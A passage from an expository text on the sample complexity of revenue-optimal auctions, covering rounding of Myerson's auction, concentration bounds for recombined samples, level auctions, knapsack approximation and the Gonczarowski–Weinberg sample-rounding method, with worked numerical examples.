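Bids outside the interval win or lose as they did before. A bid inside it used to win if it was at least $w$, and now wins if an independent draw from the same distribution is at least $w$, which has the same probability. Anna therefore wins exactly as often as before, at a price that differs by less than $\eta$. Expected revenue changes by less than $\eta$ times the probability that she wins at a price strictly inside this interval.

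We repeat this for every interval of every bidder. Random rounding doesn't change anyone's overall probability of winning, and at most one bidder wins, so the revenue averaged over the random roundings differs from the original by less than $\eta$ times the probability of a sale. At least one fixed rounding therefore loses less than $\eta$ in revenue.

The proof assumes only that the original auction is truthful and deterministic and that the values are independent. No better bound holds for all distributions, even with one bidder. If the bidder's value is almost always just below $\eta$, the optimal price earns nearly $\eta$, whereas a coarse auction either gives him the item for free or almost never sells it.

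The loss can be small, as with the two bidders from the first section, where Anna's value is uniform on [0,1] and Ben's is uniform on [0,2]. Let $\eta=0.25$ and suppose the draws are those in the table, which omits the intervals with negative virtual values.

| Bidder | Interval starts at | Value drawn | Virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1.75 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Ben | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anna | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
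| Ben | 1.25 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If Anna bids 0.8 and Ben bids 1.4, the rounded auction sells to Anna for 0.75, while Myerson's auction would have sold to Ben for 1.3. If Ben bids 1.5 instead, he wins in both auctions, but he pays 1.5 in the rounded one and 1.3 in Myerson's. Averaged over all bids, the rounded auction earns 0.641 and Myerson's 0.646. The loss is about 0.005, well below the bound of 0.25.

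### Finding a good rounding efficiently

The seller doesn't know $F$, so she rounds the auction using $\hat F$ instead. To draw from a bidder's distribution within an interval, she picks one of his records there at random. She could draw many roundings this way and keep the one that earns the most on $\hat F$, but Gonczarowski and Nisan also give a deterministic search.

The seller goes through the bidders one at a time, and through each bidder's intervals in turn. For each interval, she tries each of his records in it as the fixed value, computes the resulting auction's revenue on $\hat F$, and keeps the best one. By the argument above, the average over these records loses less than $\eta$ times the probability that he wins at a price strictly inside the interval, and the best record does at least as well as the average. Rounding one of a bidder's intervals doesn't affect these probabilities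 for his other intervals, and the probabilities add up to at most 1. Rounding all of his intervals therefore loses less than $\eta$, and the whole search loses less than $n\eta$.

The factor $n$ appears because a fixed choice for one bidder, unlike a random one, can change how often the others win. The bidders' winning probabilities, each measured when the search reaches that bidder, may then add up to more than 1. Gonczarowski and Nisan leave open whether an efficient deterministic algorithm can reduce the loss to $\eta$.

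The search needs the exact revenue of each candidate auction on $\hat F$. With five bidders and 1,000 records each, $\hat F$ contains $10^{15}$ profiles, too many to go through one by one. But the revenue on a profile depends only on the two highest ironed virtual values, since the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have beaten the runner-up. The seller can therefore add up the revenue over winners $i$, runners-up $j$ and runner-up values $v_j$:

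$$\mathrm{Rev}(A,\hat F)=\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_{v_j}\ w\cdot\Pr[v_i\ge w]\cdot\Pr[v_j]\cdot\prod_{k\ne i,j}\Pr[k\text{ ranks below }v_j].$$

Here $w$ is the lowest bid at which $i$ outranks $j$ when $j$'s value is $v_j$, and all the probabilities are fractions of the records. A dummy rival whose virtual value is always 0 accounts for the reserve prices. For five bidders with 1,000 records each, the sum has about 20,000 terms. The search tries each of the 5,000 records once, so it computes about 100 million terms, which an ordinary computer can handle.

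This shortcut depends on the form of Myerson's auction. For truthful auctions in general, computing the revenue exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Gonczarowski and Nisan show this with bidders whose values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each bidder except the first has a weight, and the first bidder can buy the item for 1 only if the weights of the others who bid 1 add up to exactly a given target. Computing the revenue then amounts to counting the subsets of weights with that sum.

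### Rounded auctions as ordered lists

A rounded auction gives each bidder a single ironed virtual value on each interval. It lists every pair of a bidder and the lower end of one of his intervals, drops the pairs with negative virtual values, and sorts the rest by virtual value from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list, and the first bidder whose bid reaches the lower end in his pair wins.

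The table above is such a list. Ben wins if he bids at least 1.5. Otherwise, Anna wins if she bids at least 0.75, then Ben if he bids at least 1, and then Anna if she bids at least 0.5. The winner pays the lowest of their thresholds at which they would still have won. This auction resembles a level auction whose thresholds all lie on a fixed grid, but it allows more freedom in ranking one bidder's thresholds against another's.

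Each bidder has at most $\lfloor H/\eta\rfloor+1$ thresholds, so there are at most

$$M=n\big(\lfloor H/\eta\rfloor+1\big)$$

pairs to put in order. A bidder's ironed virtual value never falls as his bid rises, so his thresholds always appear from highest to lowest. The sequence of names alone (Ben, Ben, Anna, Ben, Ben, Anna) therefore determines the whole list. Each of the $M$ places holds one of $n$ names or stays empty, so there are at most $(n+1)^M$ lists. This number is enormous, but the number of records needed depends on its logarithm, which is only $M\ln(n+1)$.

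### Recombining the records

To use this count, the seller needs to know how far one auction's revenue on $\hat F$ can be from its revenue on $F$. For an auction $A$ fixed before she collects the records, the average revenue over the $N$ observed profiles is an average of $N$ independent numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from $A$'s revenue on $F$ by $\eta$ or more is at most $2e^{-2N\eta^2/H^2}$.

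The revenue on $\hat F$ is instead an average over all $N^n$ ways of combining one of Anna's records with one of Ben's and one of each other bidder's, whether or not those values ever occurred together. These combinations are far from independent, because each record appears in $N^{n-1}$ of them. The auction that memorises recorded profiles earns the highest value on each of them, but almost nothing on $\hat F$. With five bidders and 1,000 records each, the bids of any given four bidders in a random combination match a recorded profile with probability about one in a billion.

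Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, proved the inequality that the seller needs, in order to test from a few observed rounds whether the players of a game are in equilibrium. For auctions it reads

$$\Pr\Big[\big|\mathrm{Rev}(A,\hat F)-\mathrm{Rev}(A,F)\big|\ge\eta\Big]\ \le\ \frac{4H}{\eta}\,e^{-N\eta^2/(2H^2)} .$$

The number of bidders doesn't appear in the bound.

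The proof groups the combinations into families of $N$. Each family is formed by starting from one combination and repeatedly moving every bidder to his next record, returning to the first after the last. The $N$ combinations in a family use each record exactly once, so they are $N$ independent profiles from $F$, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the family's average. A family is bad if its average differs from its expected value by more than $\eta/2$. Any given family is bad with probability at most $2e^{-N\eta^2/(2H^2)}$.

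The revenue on $\hat F$ is the average over all $N^{n-1}$ families. These families share records, so they are not independent, but the expected fraction of bad families is at most $2e^{-N\eta^2/(2H^2)}$. By Markov's inequality, this fraction reaches $\eta/(2H)$ with probability at most $(4H/\eta)e^{-N\eta^2/(2H^2)}$, which gives the stated bound. If the fraction is below $\eta/(2H)$, the bad families shift the average by less than $\eta/2$, because none is off by more than $H$, and the good ones shift it by at most $\eta/2$.

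Gonczarowski and Nisan give a shorter proof that requires every family to be good. This proof adds a factor of $N^{n-1}$ to the bound, so the number of records needed does grow with $n$ but stays polynomial. Devanur, Huang and Psomas (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Auctions with Side Information*, shuffle each bidder's records at random instead of shifting them. Their bound also depends on the auction's expected revenue, so fewer records are needed when that revenue is well below a quarter of $H$.

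The inequality assumes that each bidder has his own records. If identical bidders share one pool, a combination can use the same record twice, which would make two bidders' values equal too often. For this case, Gonczarowski and Nisan prove a separate version that uses only combinations of different records.

### From the records to new bidders

The seller sets $\eta=\varepsilon/(n+2)$. She needs the revenues on $\hat F$ and on $F$ to agree to within $\eta$ for every auction on the list, and also for Myerson's auction for $F$, which she doesn't know but which doesn't depend on her samples. Adding up the failure probabilities of these auctions, at most $(n+1)^M+1$ of them, and keeping the total below $\delta$ requires about

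$$N=\frac{2H^2}{\eta^2}\Big(M\ln(n+1)+\ln\frac{4H}{\eta\delta}\Big)$$

records per bidder.

Write $A^*$ for Myerson's auction for $F$, $\hat A$ for Myerson's auction for $\hat F$, and $A'$ for the rounded version of $\hat A$ that the seller runs. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Rev}(A^*,F)&<\mathrm{Rev}(A^*,\hat F)+\eta\\
&\le\mathrm{Rev}(\hat A,\hat F)+\eta\\
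&<\mathrm{Rev}(A',\hat F)+(n+1)\eta\\
&<\mathrm{Rev}(A',F)+(n+2)\eta .
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last steps use the concentration bound. The second holds because $\hat A$ is optimal for $\hat F$, and the third because the greedy search loses less than $n\eta$. Since $(n+2)\eta=\varepsilon$, the seller's auction is optimal up to an additive $\varepsilon$. The proof doesn't use the revenue of the unrounded auction $\hat A$ on new bidders, which the seller can't bound by counting auctions.

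For five bidders, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the intervals are 1/70 wide, each bidder has 701 thresholds, and the formula gives a sample size of about 6 billion records per bidder. The search time grows with the square of the number of records, so at this scale the algorithm is efficient only in the sense that its running time is polynomial.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of records grows like $H^3n^4/\varepsilon^3$ when there are many bidders. Three of the four factors of $n$ come from making the intervals narrow enough, and the permitted error small enough, to absorb the greedy search's loss of $n\eta$. Devanur and colleagues avoid these three factors by rounding the samples instead of the auction, and need about $H^3n/\varepsilon^3$ records. In the five-bidder case, they need 5 million records instead of 1.7 billion, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

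Even then, the size of the list contributes one factor of $1/\varepsilon$, as the number of levels does in a level auction. Guo and colleagues observe that any such list seems to need a size exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, because otherwise its auctions could distinguish only a fixed number of values, however small the error.

Gonczarowski and Nisan did not know whether the unrounded auction $\hat A$ ever overfits when values are bounded. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions*, proved that for one item, and for matroids, $\hat A$ is optimal up to an additive $\varepsilon$ without rounding, given about $n/\varepsilon^2$ records per bidder and values in [0,1]. Their proof does not count auctions, but it relies on a monotonicity property that researchers have established only for matroids. Rounding to a finite list doesn't need that property,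 and Gonczarowski and Nisan extend the rounding approach to any family of winning sets, including the public project, by counting the auctions differently.

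## Auctions in which any family of winning sets may be allowed

A seller with one item needs to know only which bidder has the highest virtual value and whether it is above zero, so an ordered list of bidders and thresholds describes her auction completely. For a public project, she needs to know whether the virtual values add up to more than zero, which their order doesn't always determine. Suppose a bridge would serve Anna and Ben. If their virtual values are 3 and −2, the total is 1 and the seller should build it. If they are 3 and −4, the total is −1 and she should not. Anna is above zero and Ben is below it both times, so a list that ranks only Anna, Ben and zero can't distinguish the two cases.

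The hall, where A excludes B and C, has the same problem without any negative numbers. If C's virtual value drops from 0.3 to 0.1 while A's stays at 0.6 and B's at 0.4, the best set changes from B and C to A alone, although the order of the three hasn't changed.

### Levels with fixed virtual values

To handle any family of allowed sets, Morgenstern and Roughgarden assign a number $\Phi_\tau$ to each level $\tau$ of a $t$-level auction. This number is the same for every bidder and estimates the virtual value of anyone on that level. Each bidder still has his own $t$ thresholds. For each allowed set, the auction adds the numbers for its members' levels, and the set with the highest total wins. An order of the sets, fixed in advance, breaks ties. The seller learns the thresholds from her records but fixes the numbers beforehand.

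In the bridge example, suppose Anna's value is uniform on [0,1], Ben's is uniform on [0,2], and the levels' numbers rise in steps of 0.5. A seller who knew these distributions would set each bidder's threshold for a level at the point where the bidder's virtual value reaches that level's number.

| Number for the level | Anna's threshold | Ben's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
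| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Suppose the seller builds when the total is 0 or more. If Anna bids 0.8 and Ben bids 0.9, their levels carry 0.5 and −0.5, so the seller builds. If either bid were a level lower, the seller wouldn't build, so each pays 0.75. Myerson's auction would also build, but would charge Anna 0.6 and Ben 0.7. If Ben bids 0.74 instead, his level carries −1 and the seller doesn't build, although the true virtual values add up to 0.08. The level auction therefore builds less often, at higher prices. Averaged over all bids, it earns 17/32, about 0.531, and Myerson's auction earns 13/24, about 0.542.

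The payments follow a similar pattern under any constraint. If a winner lowers his bid, the total of every set that contains him falls by the same amount. The winning set $S$ therefore stays ahead of the other sets that contain him, and he loses only when a set without him overtakes it. Let $T$ be the best allowed set without him, and write $\Phi(j)$ for the number of bidder $j$'s level. Winner $i$ pays his threshold for the lowest level $\tau$ at which

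$$\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}\Phi(j)+\Phi_\tau\ \ge\ \sum_{j\in T}\Phi(j),$$

with a strict inequality if the tie-breaking order prefers $T$. For the bridge, $T$ is the empty set and the right-hand side is 0.

Fixing the numbers in advance keeps the class easy to learn. If two auctions agree on each bidder's level in every recorded profile, they also choose the same winners, which might not hold if the seller learned the numbers too. The counting argument for matroids therefore applies unchanged, and the pseudo-dimension is still $O(nt\log(nt))$.

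### How many levels the totals need

For one item, it was enough to space the levels further apart at high virtual values. This no longer works when positive and negative virtual values can nearly cancel. For example, if two bidders have virtual values of 100 and −99, rounding each down by 1 per cent changes the total from 1 to about −1, and the seller wrongly refuses to build.

Morgenstern and Roughgarden therefore use equal steps of $\varepsilon/n$, running from $-nH$ up to $H$, which takes

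$$t=\frac{Hn^2}{\varepsilon}+\frac{Hn}{\varepsilon}$$

levels. With each threshold where the bidder's ironed virtual value $\varphi_i$ reaches the level's number, the number is never above the virtual value and falls short of it by at most $\varepsilon/n$. Let $S$ be the set that the level auction chooses and $S^*$ the set that Myerson's auction chooses. Then

$$\sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i\ \ge\ \sum_{i\in S}\Phi(i)\ \ge\ \sum_{i\in S^*}\Phi(i)\ \ge\ \sum_{i\in S^*}\varphi_i-\varepsilon .$$

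The first inequality holds because the numbers are never overestimates. The middle one holds because $S$ has the highest total, and the last because $S^*$ has at most $n$ members. In both auctions, expected revenue equals the winners' expected total ironed virtual value, so the level auction loses at most $\varepsilon$ in expected revenue.

The numbers can start at $-nH$ because the seller may serve nobody, which is the only condition that Morgenstern and Roughgarden place on the family of winning sets. Virtual values have no lower limit, but if one bidder's is below $-nH$, every set that contains him has a negative total, since the others can add at most $(n-1)H$. The empty set is then better, so the seller doesn't need to measure his virtual value more precisely. If she had to serve either A or B, she might have to compare virtual values of $-500nH$ and $-700nH$, and no finite number of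 levels could distinguish all such pairs.

They have the auction choose the empty set whenever any bidder bids below his lowest threshold. This works for the bridge, which serves everybody. In the hall, however, a very low bid from A would stop B and C from winning, and the bound above would fail. The seller should instead rule out only the sets that contain such a bidder. The bound then holds for every family that includes the empty set.

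The guarantee is additive, and whether it is also multiplicative depends on whether values can be close to 0. Morgenstern and Roughgarden instead explain the additive guarantee by saying that the optimal revenue can be arbitrarily close to 0 when the constraint isn't downward-closed. If values can be close to 0, all the revenue may come from a rare buyer who doesn't appear in the records, even with a single bidder. If all values are at least 1, the seller can always serve some non-empty allowed set and charge each member 1. The optimal revenue is then at least 1, so the additive guarantee is also a multiplicative one, even for the bridge.

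Revenue can now be as high as $nH$, and the pseudo-dimension is about $nt$ with $t\approx Hn^2/\varepsilon$, so without logarithms the number of samples is

$$\Big(\frac{nH}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\cdot n\cdot\frac{Hn^2}{\varepsilon}=\frac{H^3n^5}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

For five bidders, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each bidder has 3,000 levels, and the formula with its logarithms included gives about 220 billion profiles, compared with 40 million for one item. Most of the factors of $n$ come from the number of bidders who can win together. If that number is at most $k$, steps of $\varepsilon/k$ starting at $-kH$ are enough, and the same calculation gives $H^3nk^4/\varepsilon^3$.

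### Rounding when several bidders win

Morgenstern and Roughgarden again give no efficient way to find the best thresholds. Gonczarowski and Nisan avoid the search, as they do for one item, by taking Myerson's auction for the product empirical distribution $\hat F$ and randomly rounding it to intervals of width $\eta$. Several winners' prices can now change at once, each by less than $\eta$, so the average loss is less than $\eta$ times the expected number of winners, and therefore at most $k\eta$.

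The seller still has to find a good rounding. Computing each candidate's revenue on $\hat F$ exactly, as she could with one item, now takes time exponential in the number of winners. Gonczarowski and Nisan use simulation instead. The seller draws $D$ roundings at random, tries each one on the same $E$ profiles drawn from $\hat F$, and keeps the one with the highest average revenue. Since revenue is at most $kH$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

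$$D=\frac{9k^2H^2}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac2\delta,\qquad E=\frac{9k^2H^2}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4D}{\delta}$$

are enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of the roundings she drew earns within $\eta/3$ of the average rounding, and all her estimates are within $\eta/3$ of the truth. Her choice therefore loses less than $(k+1)\eta$. The running time is polynomial but enormous. For the five-bidder bridge with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\eta=\varepsilon/8$, she has to try about 270 million roundings on 1.7 billion profiles each.

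The algorithm doesn't need a separate source of randomness. The seller can take her records in pairs, and whenever the two records in a pair differ, their order gives a fair coin toss, a trick due to John von Neumann. If the two records match in almost every pair, she won't get enough tosses, but then each bidder's value is the same in almost every record. She can use each bidder's most common value as his price and serve the allowed set with the highest total price.

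### Counting auctions with Cramer's rule

There must also be few enough rounded auctions that, for all of them at once, revenue on $\hat F$ agrees with revenue on the true distribution. A rounded auction consists of $M=n(\lfloor H/\eta\rfloor+1)$ ironed virtual values, one for each interval of each bidder. There are infinitely many ways to choose $M$ real numbers, but many of them give the same auction, because the winners depend only on how the allowed sets rank by total virtual value. Gonczarowski and Nisan prove that one can always replace the virtual values with fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most $M!$ in absolute value, without changing any outcome. The proof has four steps.

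1. Replace each virtual value with an unknown. For every combination of intervals that the bids could fall in, and for every two sets of bidders, compare the sets' totals under the original virtual values. If the totals are equal, require the unknowns to give equal totals. If one is higher, require the unknowns to make it higher by at least 1.
2. These requirements have a solution. There are finitely many comparisons, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between two totals, and dividing all the original virtual values by it satisfies every requirement.
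3. They therefore also have a corner solution, in which $M$ of the requirements hold with equality and determine all $M$ unknowns. A corner exists because the requirements include a comparison of each bidder alone with the empty set, which bounds each unknown on at least one side.
4. By Cramer's rule, each unknown in this solution is one determinant divided by another. The entries are all −1, 0 or 1, because a bidder is either in a set or not and the required differences are 0 or 1. A determinant of size $M\times M$ is a sum of $M!$ products of such entries, so it is a whole number between $-M!$ and $M!$.

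In the bridge example, Anna's virtual value is 3 and Ben's is −2 in one interval and −4 in another. Call the unknowns $a$, $b$ and $c$. The requirements include

$$b\le-1,\qquad a+b\ge1,\qquad a+c\le-1 .$$

If all three hold with equality, then $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=-3$, and these numbers also satisfy the remaining requirements. The seller can use 2, −1 and −3 in place of 3, −2 and −4 and still build the bridge in exactly the same cases.

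Each of the $M$ numbers can take at most $2(M!)^2+1$ values, so there are at most $(2(M!)^2+1)^M$ rounded auctions. The logarithm of this bound is about $2M^2\ln M$, compared with $M\ln(n+1)$ for the ordered lists that describe one-item auctions. The logarithm is still polynomial, and so is the number of records. With $\eta=\varepsilon/(k+3)$, the rest of the one-item proof carries over, and the learned auction is optimal up to an additive $\varepsilon$.

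The bound is very loose, though. For the five-bidder bridge, $M$ is 4,005 and the logarithm is about 234 million, so the bound is about 7.5 quadrillion records per bidder. That is far more than the 220 billion profiles for level auctions, so the efficient algorithm has a much weaker sample guarantee.

The lemma compares all pairs of sets, whether or not the seller may choose them, so the same bound holds for every all-or-nothing constraint. It also holds if the seller may use lotteries over the winning sets, because the total for a lottery is an average of the totals of its sets, and the best of those sets does at least as well.

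In a position auction, a bidder in a lower slot gets fewer clicks, which counts as a smaller share, so allocations are not all-or-nothing. The order of the virtual values is still enough to determine the best allocation. If a bidder with virtual value $\varphi$ sits in a slot with share $x$, and one with a higher virtual value $\varphi'$ sits in a slot with a smaller share $x'$, swapping them adds $(x-x')(\varphi'-\varphi)$ to the total virtual value, weighted by share. The seller should therefore fill the slots in decreasing order of virtual value, starting with the best slot, and the ordered lists describe her auction.

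Suppose two slots have shares 1 and 0.4, and the seller may leave a slot empty. If Anna bids 0.8 and Ben bids 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so Anna gets the upper slot and Ben gets the lower one. Anna needed to bid at least 0.5 to win the lower slot and 0.7 to win the upper one, so she pays $0.4\cdot0.5+0.6\cdot0.7=0.62$. Ben pays his reserve of 1 times his share of 0.4, or 0.4.

### When the best set is hard to find

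Even with enough records, the seller may not be able to run Myerson's auction, because for every profile of bids she has to find the allowed outcome with the highest total virtual value. Gonczarowski and Nisan call a constraint tractable if an algorithm can do this in polynomial time. The public project is tractable, since the seller only has to add up $n$ numbers. Matroids are also tractable, since she can use the greedy rule.

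A knapsack constraint is not tractable unless P = NP. Each bidder has a size, and a set of bidders may win if their sizes total at most a fixed capacity. For example, advertisers might want spots of different lengths in a 60-second commercial break. The hall is a small knapsack with capacity 2, where A has size 2 and B and C have size 1 each. With three bidders the seller can check every set, but with many bidders she faces the KNAPSACK problem, which is NP-complete. Both the level auctions and the counting lemma cover knapsacks, so a seller with unlimited computing time could still come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue from polynomially many records.

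A seller with limited computing time can use an approximation algorithm that always finds an allowed set whose total virtual value is at least $1/C$ of the highest possible. For knapsacks, Gonczarowski and Nisan cite an algorithm by Mu'alem and Nisan with $C=2$. It ignores bidders with negative virtual values, ranks the others by virtual value per unit of size, and admits each one who still fits, in that order. It then chooses either this set or the single bidder with the highest virtual value, whichever has the larger total.

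The algorithm gets at least half of the best total. The first bidder in the ranking who doesn't fit, together with those admitted before him, would more than fill the capacity. These bidders have the highest virtual values per unit of size, so their combined virtual value is at least that of the best set. Either he alone or the bidders admitted before him must therefore have at least half of the best total. The result can be close to half. Suppose A and B each want 30 seconds and have virtual values of 3, while C wants 31 seconds and has 3.2. C ranks first and leaves too little room for A or B, so the algorithm gets 3.2 when the best total is 6.

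The approximation algorithm must also be monotone, or no payments would make the auction truthful. The knapsack algorithm is monotone because a winner who raises his bid moves up the ranking and still fits, and any total that overtakes his set's total must include him. Its expected revenue is its expected total ironed virtual value, which is at least $1/C$ of the optimum. Gonczarowski and Nisan show that the learned version earns at least

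$$\frac{\mathrm{Opt}}{C}-\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where Opt is the optimal revenue for the true distribution. For knapsacks, this is half the optimum, minus $\varepsilon$.

The proof needs a new count, because an approximation algorithm may use more information than the order of the totals. Suppose A wants 30 seconds and B wants 10, and B's virtual value is 1.2. If A's virtual value is either 3 or 4, A has a higher total than B, and both totals are above zero. But B's virtual value per second is 0.12, while A's is 0.1 in the first case and 0.133 in the second, so B ranks first in one case and A in the other. The fractions from the counting lemma preserve the order of the totals but might not preserve this ranking. For the knapsack algorithm, the $M$ ratios of virtual value to size have at most about $M^M$ possible orders, so accounting for them adds only about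 $M\ln M$ to the logarithm of the count. In general, Gonczarowski and Nisan require that the logarithm of the number of rounded auctions be polynomial. This holds, for example, for any algorithm that reads only polynomially many bits of each virtual value.

### Constraints on shares

Gonczarowski and Nisan's method also works for a tractable constraint on shares, provided that the logarithm of the number of rounded auctions is polynomial. They could not show that this condition holds for every set $X$ of allocations in $[0,1]^n$. Comparing two allocations $x$ and $y$ means comparing $\sum_i x_i\varphi_i$ with $\sum_i y_i\varphi_i$, so the entries in the determinants are differences between shares, which can be any real numbers between −1 and 1. If there are finitely many allocations and every share is a multiple of $1/100$, multiplying the entries by 100 makes them whole numbers, and the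 argument still works with these larger numbers. With arbitrary shares, the determinants need not be whole numbers, and a denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero.

With infinitely many allocations, the number of different rounded auctions may be infinite. Under the constraint $x_A^2+x_B^2\le1$, for example, every change in the ratio of two positive virtual values changes the best allocation, so there are infinitely many rounded auctions even if all of a bidder's possible bids lie in one interval. Step 2 of the proof also fails, because it divides by the smallest difference between totals, and these differences can be arbitrarily small.

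Level auctions run into a different difficulty, because their numbers can start at $-nH$ only when every winner receives a full unit. If the seller can give a bidder a hundredth of a unit, serving him may be worthwhile even when his virtual value is $-2nH$, because this subtracts only $0.02nH$ from the total virtual value. Gonczarowski and Nisan left general constraints on shares as an open question. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018) answered it in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* by counting the possible sets of rounded records instead of the auctions.

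## Fractional allocations and arbitrary constraints

Gonczarowski and Weinberg learn an auction for any set $X$ of allocations inside $[0,1]^n$ by having the seller round her samples before she designs the auction.

1. Round every record down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute Myerson's auction under $X$ for the product empirical distribution of the rounded records.
3. Round each new bid down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$, run the auction from step 2 on the rounded bids, and take the payments from the payment formula.

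Here $\varepsilon$ is the width of the grid. The total loss of revenue will be a few times larger.

Anna and Ben share a resource, and their shares must satisfy $x_A^2+x_B^2\le1$. Their values are at most 1, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. Anna's recorded values are 0.93, 0.81, 0.66, 0.47 and 0.25, and Ben's are 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.30.

| Rounded value | Anna's records | Anna's virtual value | Ben's records | Ben's virtual value |
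|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

If Anna now bids 0.85 and Ben bids 0.7, the seller rounds the bids to 0.8 and 0.6, and the virtual values are also 0.8 and 0.6. Under this constraint, the total virtual value is highest when the shares are proportional to the virtual values, provided both are positive, so Anna gets a share of 0.8 and Ben gets 0.6. Anna would have received about 0.316 for any bid from 0.6 to just below 0.8, and nothing for a lower bid. She therefore pays 0.6 per unit for the first 0.316 and 0.8 per unit for the rest, about 0.577 in total. Ben pays $0.6\cdot0.6=0.36$. Ben has no records that round to 0.8, so if he bids 0.9, the seller treats his bid as 0.6.

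Devanur and colleagues had already used this algorithm for one item, with a proof that counts rankings. With one item and a grid of $|V|$ values, the winner depends only on how the auction ranks the $n|V|$ pairs of a bidder and a grid value, so there are at most $(n|V|)^{n|V|}$ possible auctions. They extend their results to matroids and to downward-closed constraints, and for bounded values they describe the proof as identical to the one-item proof. But under a downward-closed constraint such as the hall, a ranking of individual virtual values doesn't determine the winners, so the count needs a different argument. For the shared resource, counting auctions by their outcomes doesn't work, because there are infinitely many of them.

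### Counting what goes into the optimiser

Gonczarowski and Weinberg bound the number of auctions without describing them. Step 2 is a fixed procedure that turns each input into one auction, given a fixed rule for ties, so it can't produce more auctions than there are inputs. The only part of the input that depends on the records is a table of counts like the one above.

There are at most $\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil+1$ multiples of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $H$. For each bidder, the seller counts how many of his $N$ rounded records fall on each multiple. Each count is one of the $N+1$ numbers from 0 to $N$, and the last count is whatever remains after the others, so a bidder has at most $(N+1)^{\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil}$ possible tables. For all $n$ bidders together, the number of inputs is at most

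$$(N+1)^{\,n\lceil H/\varepsilon\rceil}.$$

In the example, this count is $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, and it would be the same for a single item or a public project because it doesn't depend on $X$. The difficulties that limited the earlier methods also disappear. Virtual values can be extremely negative, shares can be any real numbers, and Morgenstern and Roughgarden's condition that the seller may serve nobody is no longer needed.

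The number of possible auctions grows as the seller collects more records, but $N$ appears only in the base of the count, so its logarithm grows like $\ln N$. The probability that a given auction's revenue on the records is misleading falls exponentially in $N$, which eventually outweighs the growth in the count. This would not work if $N$ were in the exponent. Without a fixed grid, for example, each record could take a value of its own. Even with only two possible values per record, two bidders would give $2^{2N}$ inputs if the seller had to distinguish which record took which value, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to $N$.

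The exponent stays small because the bidders' values are independent, so the seller needs only a separate table for each bidder. For five bidders with ten grid values each, that makes 50 counts. If the values were correlated, she would have to count how often each of the 100,000 combinations of values occurred, and the exponent would grow exponentially with the number of bidders. The inequality that compares an auction's revenue on recombined records with its true revenue also requires independent values.

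### Replacing rounded bids with random ones

The union bound covers the auctions that the seller might learn, but she also has to compare them with $A^*$, Myerson's auction for the true distribution $F$. $A^*$ uses exact values, whereas the learned auction uses only multiples of $\varepsilon$.

Gonczarowski and Weinberg construct an auction $A^\circ$ that adapts the optimal auction $A^*$ to bids rounded to the grid. It replaces each bidder's rounded bid $w$ with a random value drawn from his true distribution, restricted to the interval from $w$ to $w+\varepsilon$. It then chooses the allocation that $A^*$ would have chosen for the replacement values. The seller can't run this auction because she doesn't know $F$, but the proof requires only that the auction exists and doesn't depend on her records.

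Rounding a true value down and then replacing it in this way gives a value that again has distribution $F$, so $A^\circ$ allocates the same amount to each bidder, on average, as $A^*$. The payments differ slightly. When each bidder has a single value, the payment formula makes $A^\circ$ exactly truthful, because raising a rounded bid never lowers the bidder's average allocation. As in the random rounding of a finished auction, a threshold between two grid points then becomes a mixture of those two points, so the seller loses at most $\varepsilon$ per unit allocated, and at most $k\varepsilon$ in total when the rank is $k$. Devanur and colleagues use the same kind of argument for one item.

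Write $G$ for the true distribution of rounded values, $\hat G$ for the product empirical distribution of the rounded records, and $\hat A$ for the auction from step 2. The rounded bids of new bidders follow $G$, so the seller's expected revenue is exactly $\mathrm{Rev}(\hat A,G)$. Suppose every possible auction, together with $A^\circ$, earns nearly the same on $\hat G$ as on $G$, to within $\varepsilon$. Then

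$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Rev}(\hat A,G)&\ge\mathrm{Rev}(\hat A,\hat G)-\varepsilon\\
&\ge\mathrm{Rev}(A^\circ,\hat G)-\varepsilon\\
&\ge\mathrm{Rev}(A^\circ,G)-2\varepsilon\\
&\ge\mathrm{Rev}(A^*,F)-(k+2)\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The second step holds because $\hat A$ is optimal for $\hat G$, and the last is the comparison of payments above.

### A worked sample size

Let $R$ be the highest total revenue that any auction could earn on one profile. In the form that Gonczarowski and Weinberg use, the inequality for recombined records gives a probability of at most $(4R/\varepsilon)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2N/(8R^2)}$ that a fixed auction's revenue on $\hat G$ is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by the number of possible inputs and requiring the result to be at most $\delta$ gives

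$$N\ \ge\ \frac{8R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac{4R}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac1\delta+n\Big\lceil\frac H\varepsilon\Big\rceil\ln(N+1)\Big).$$

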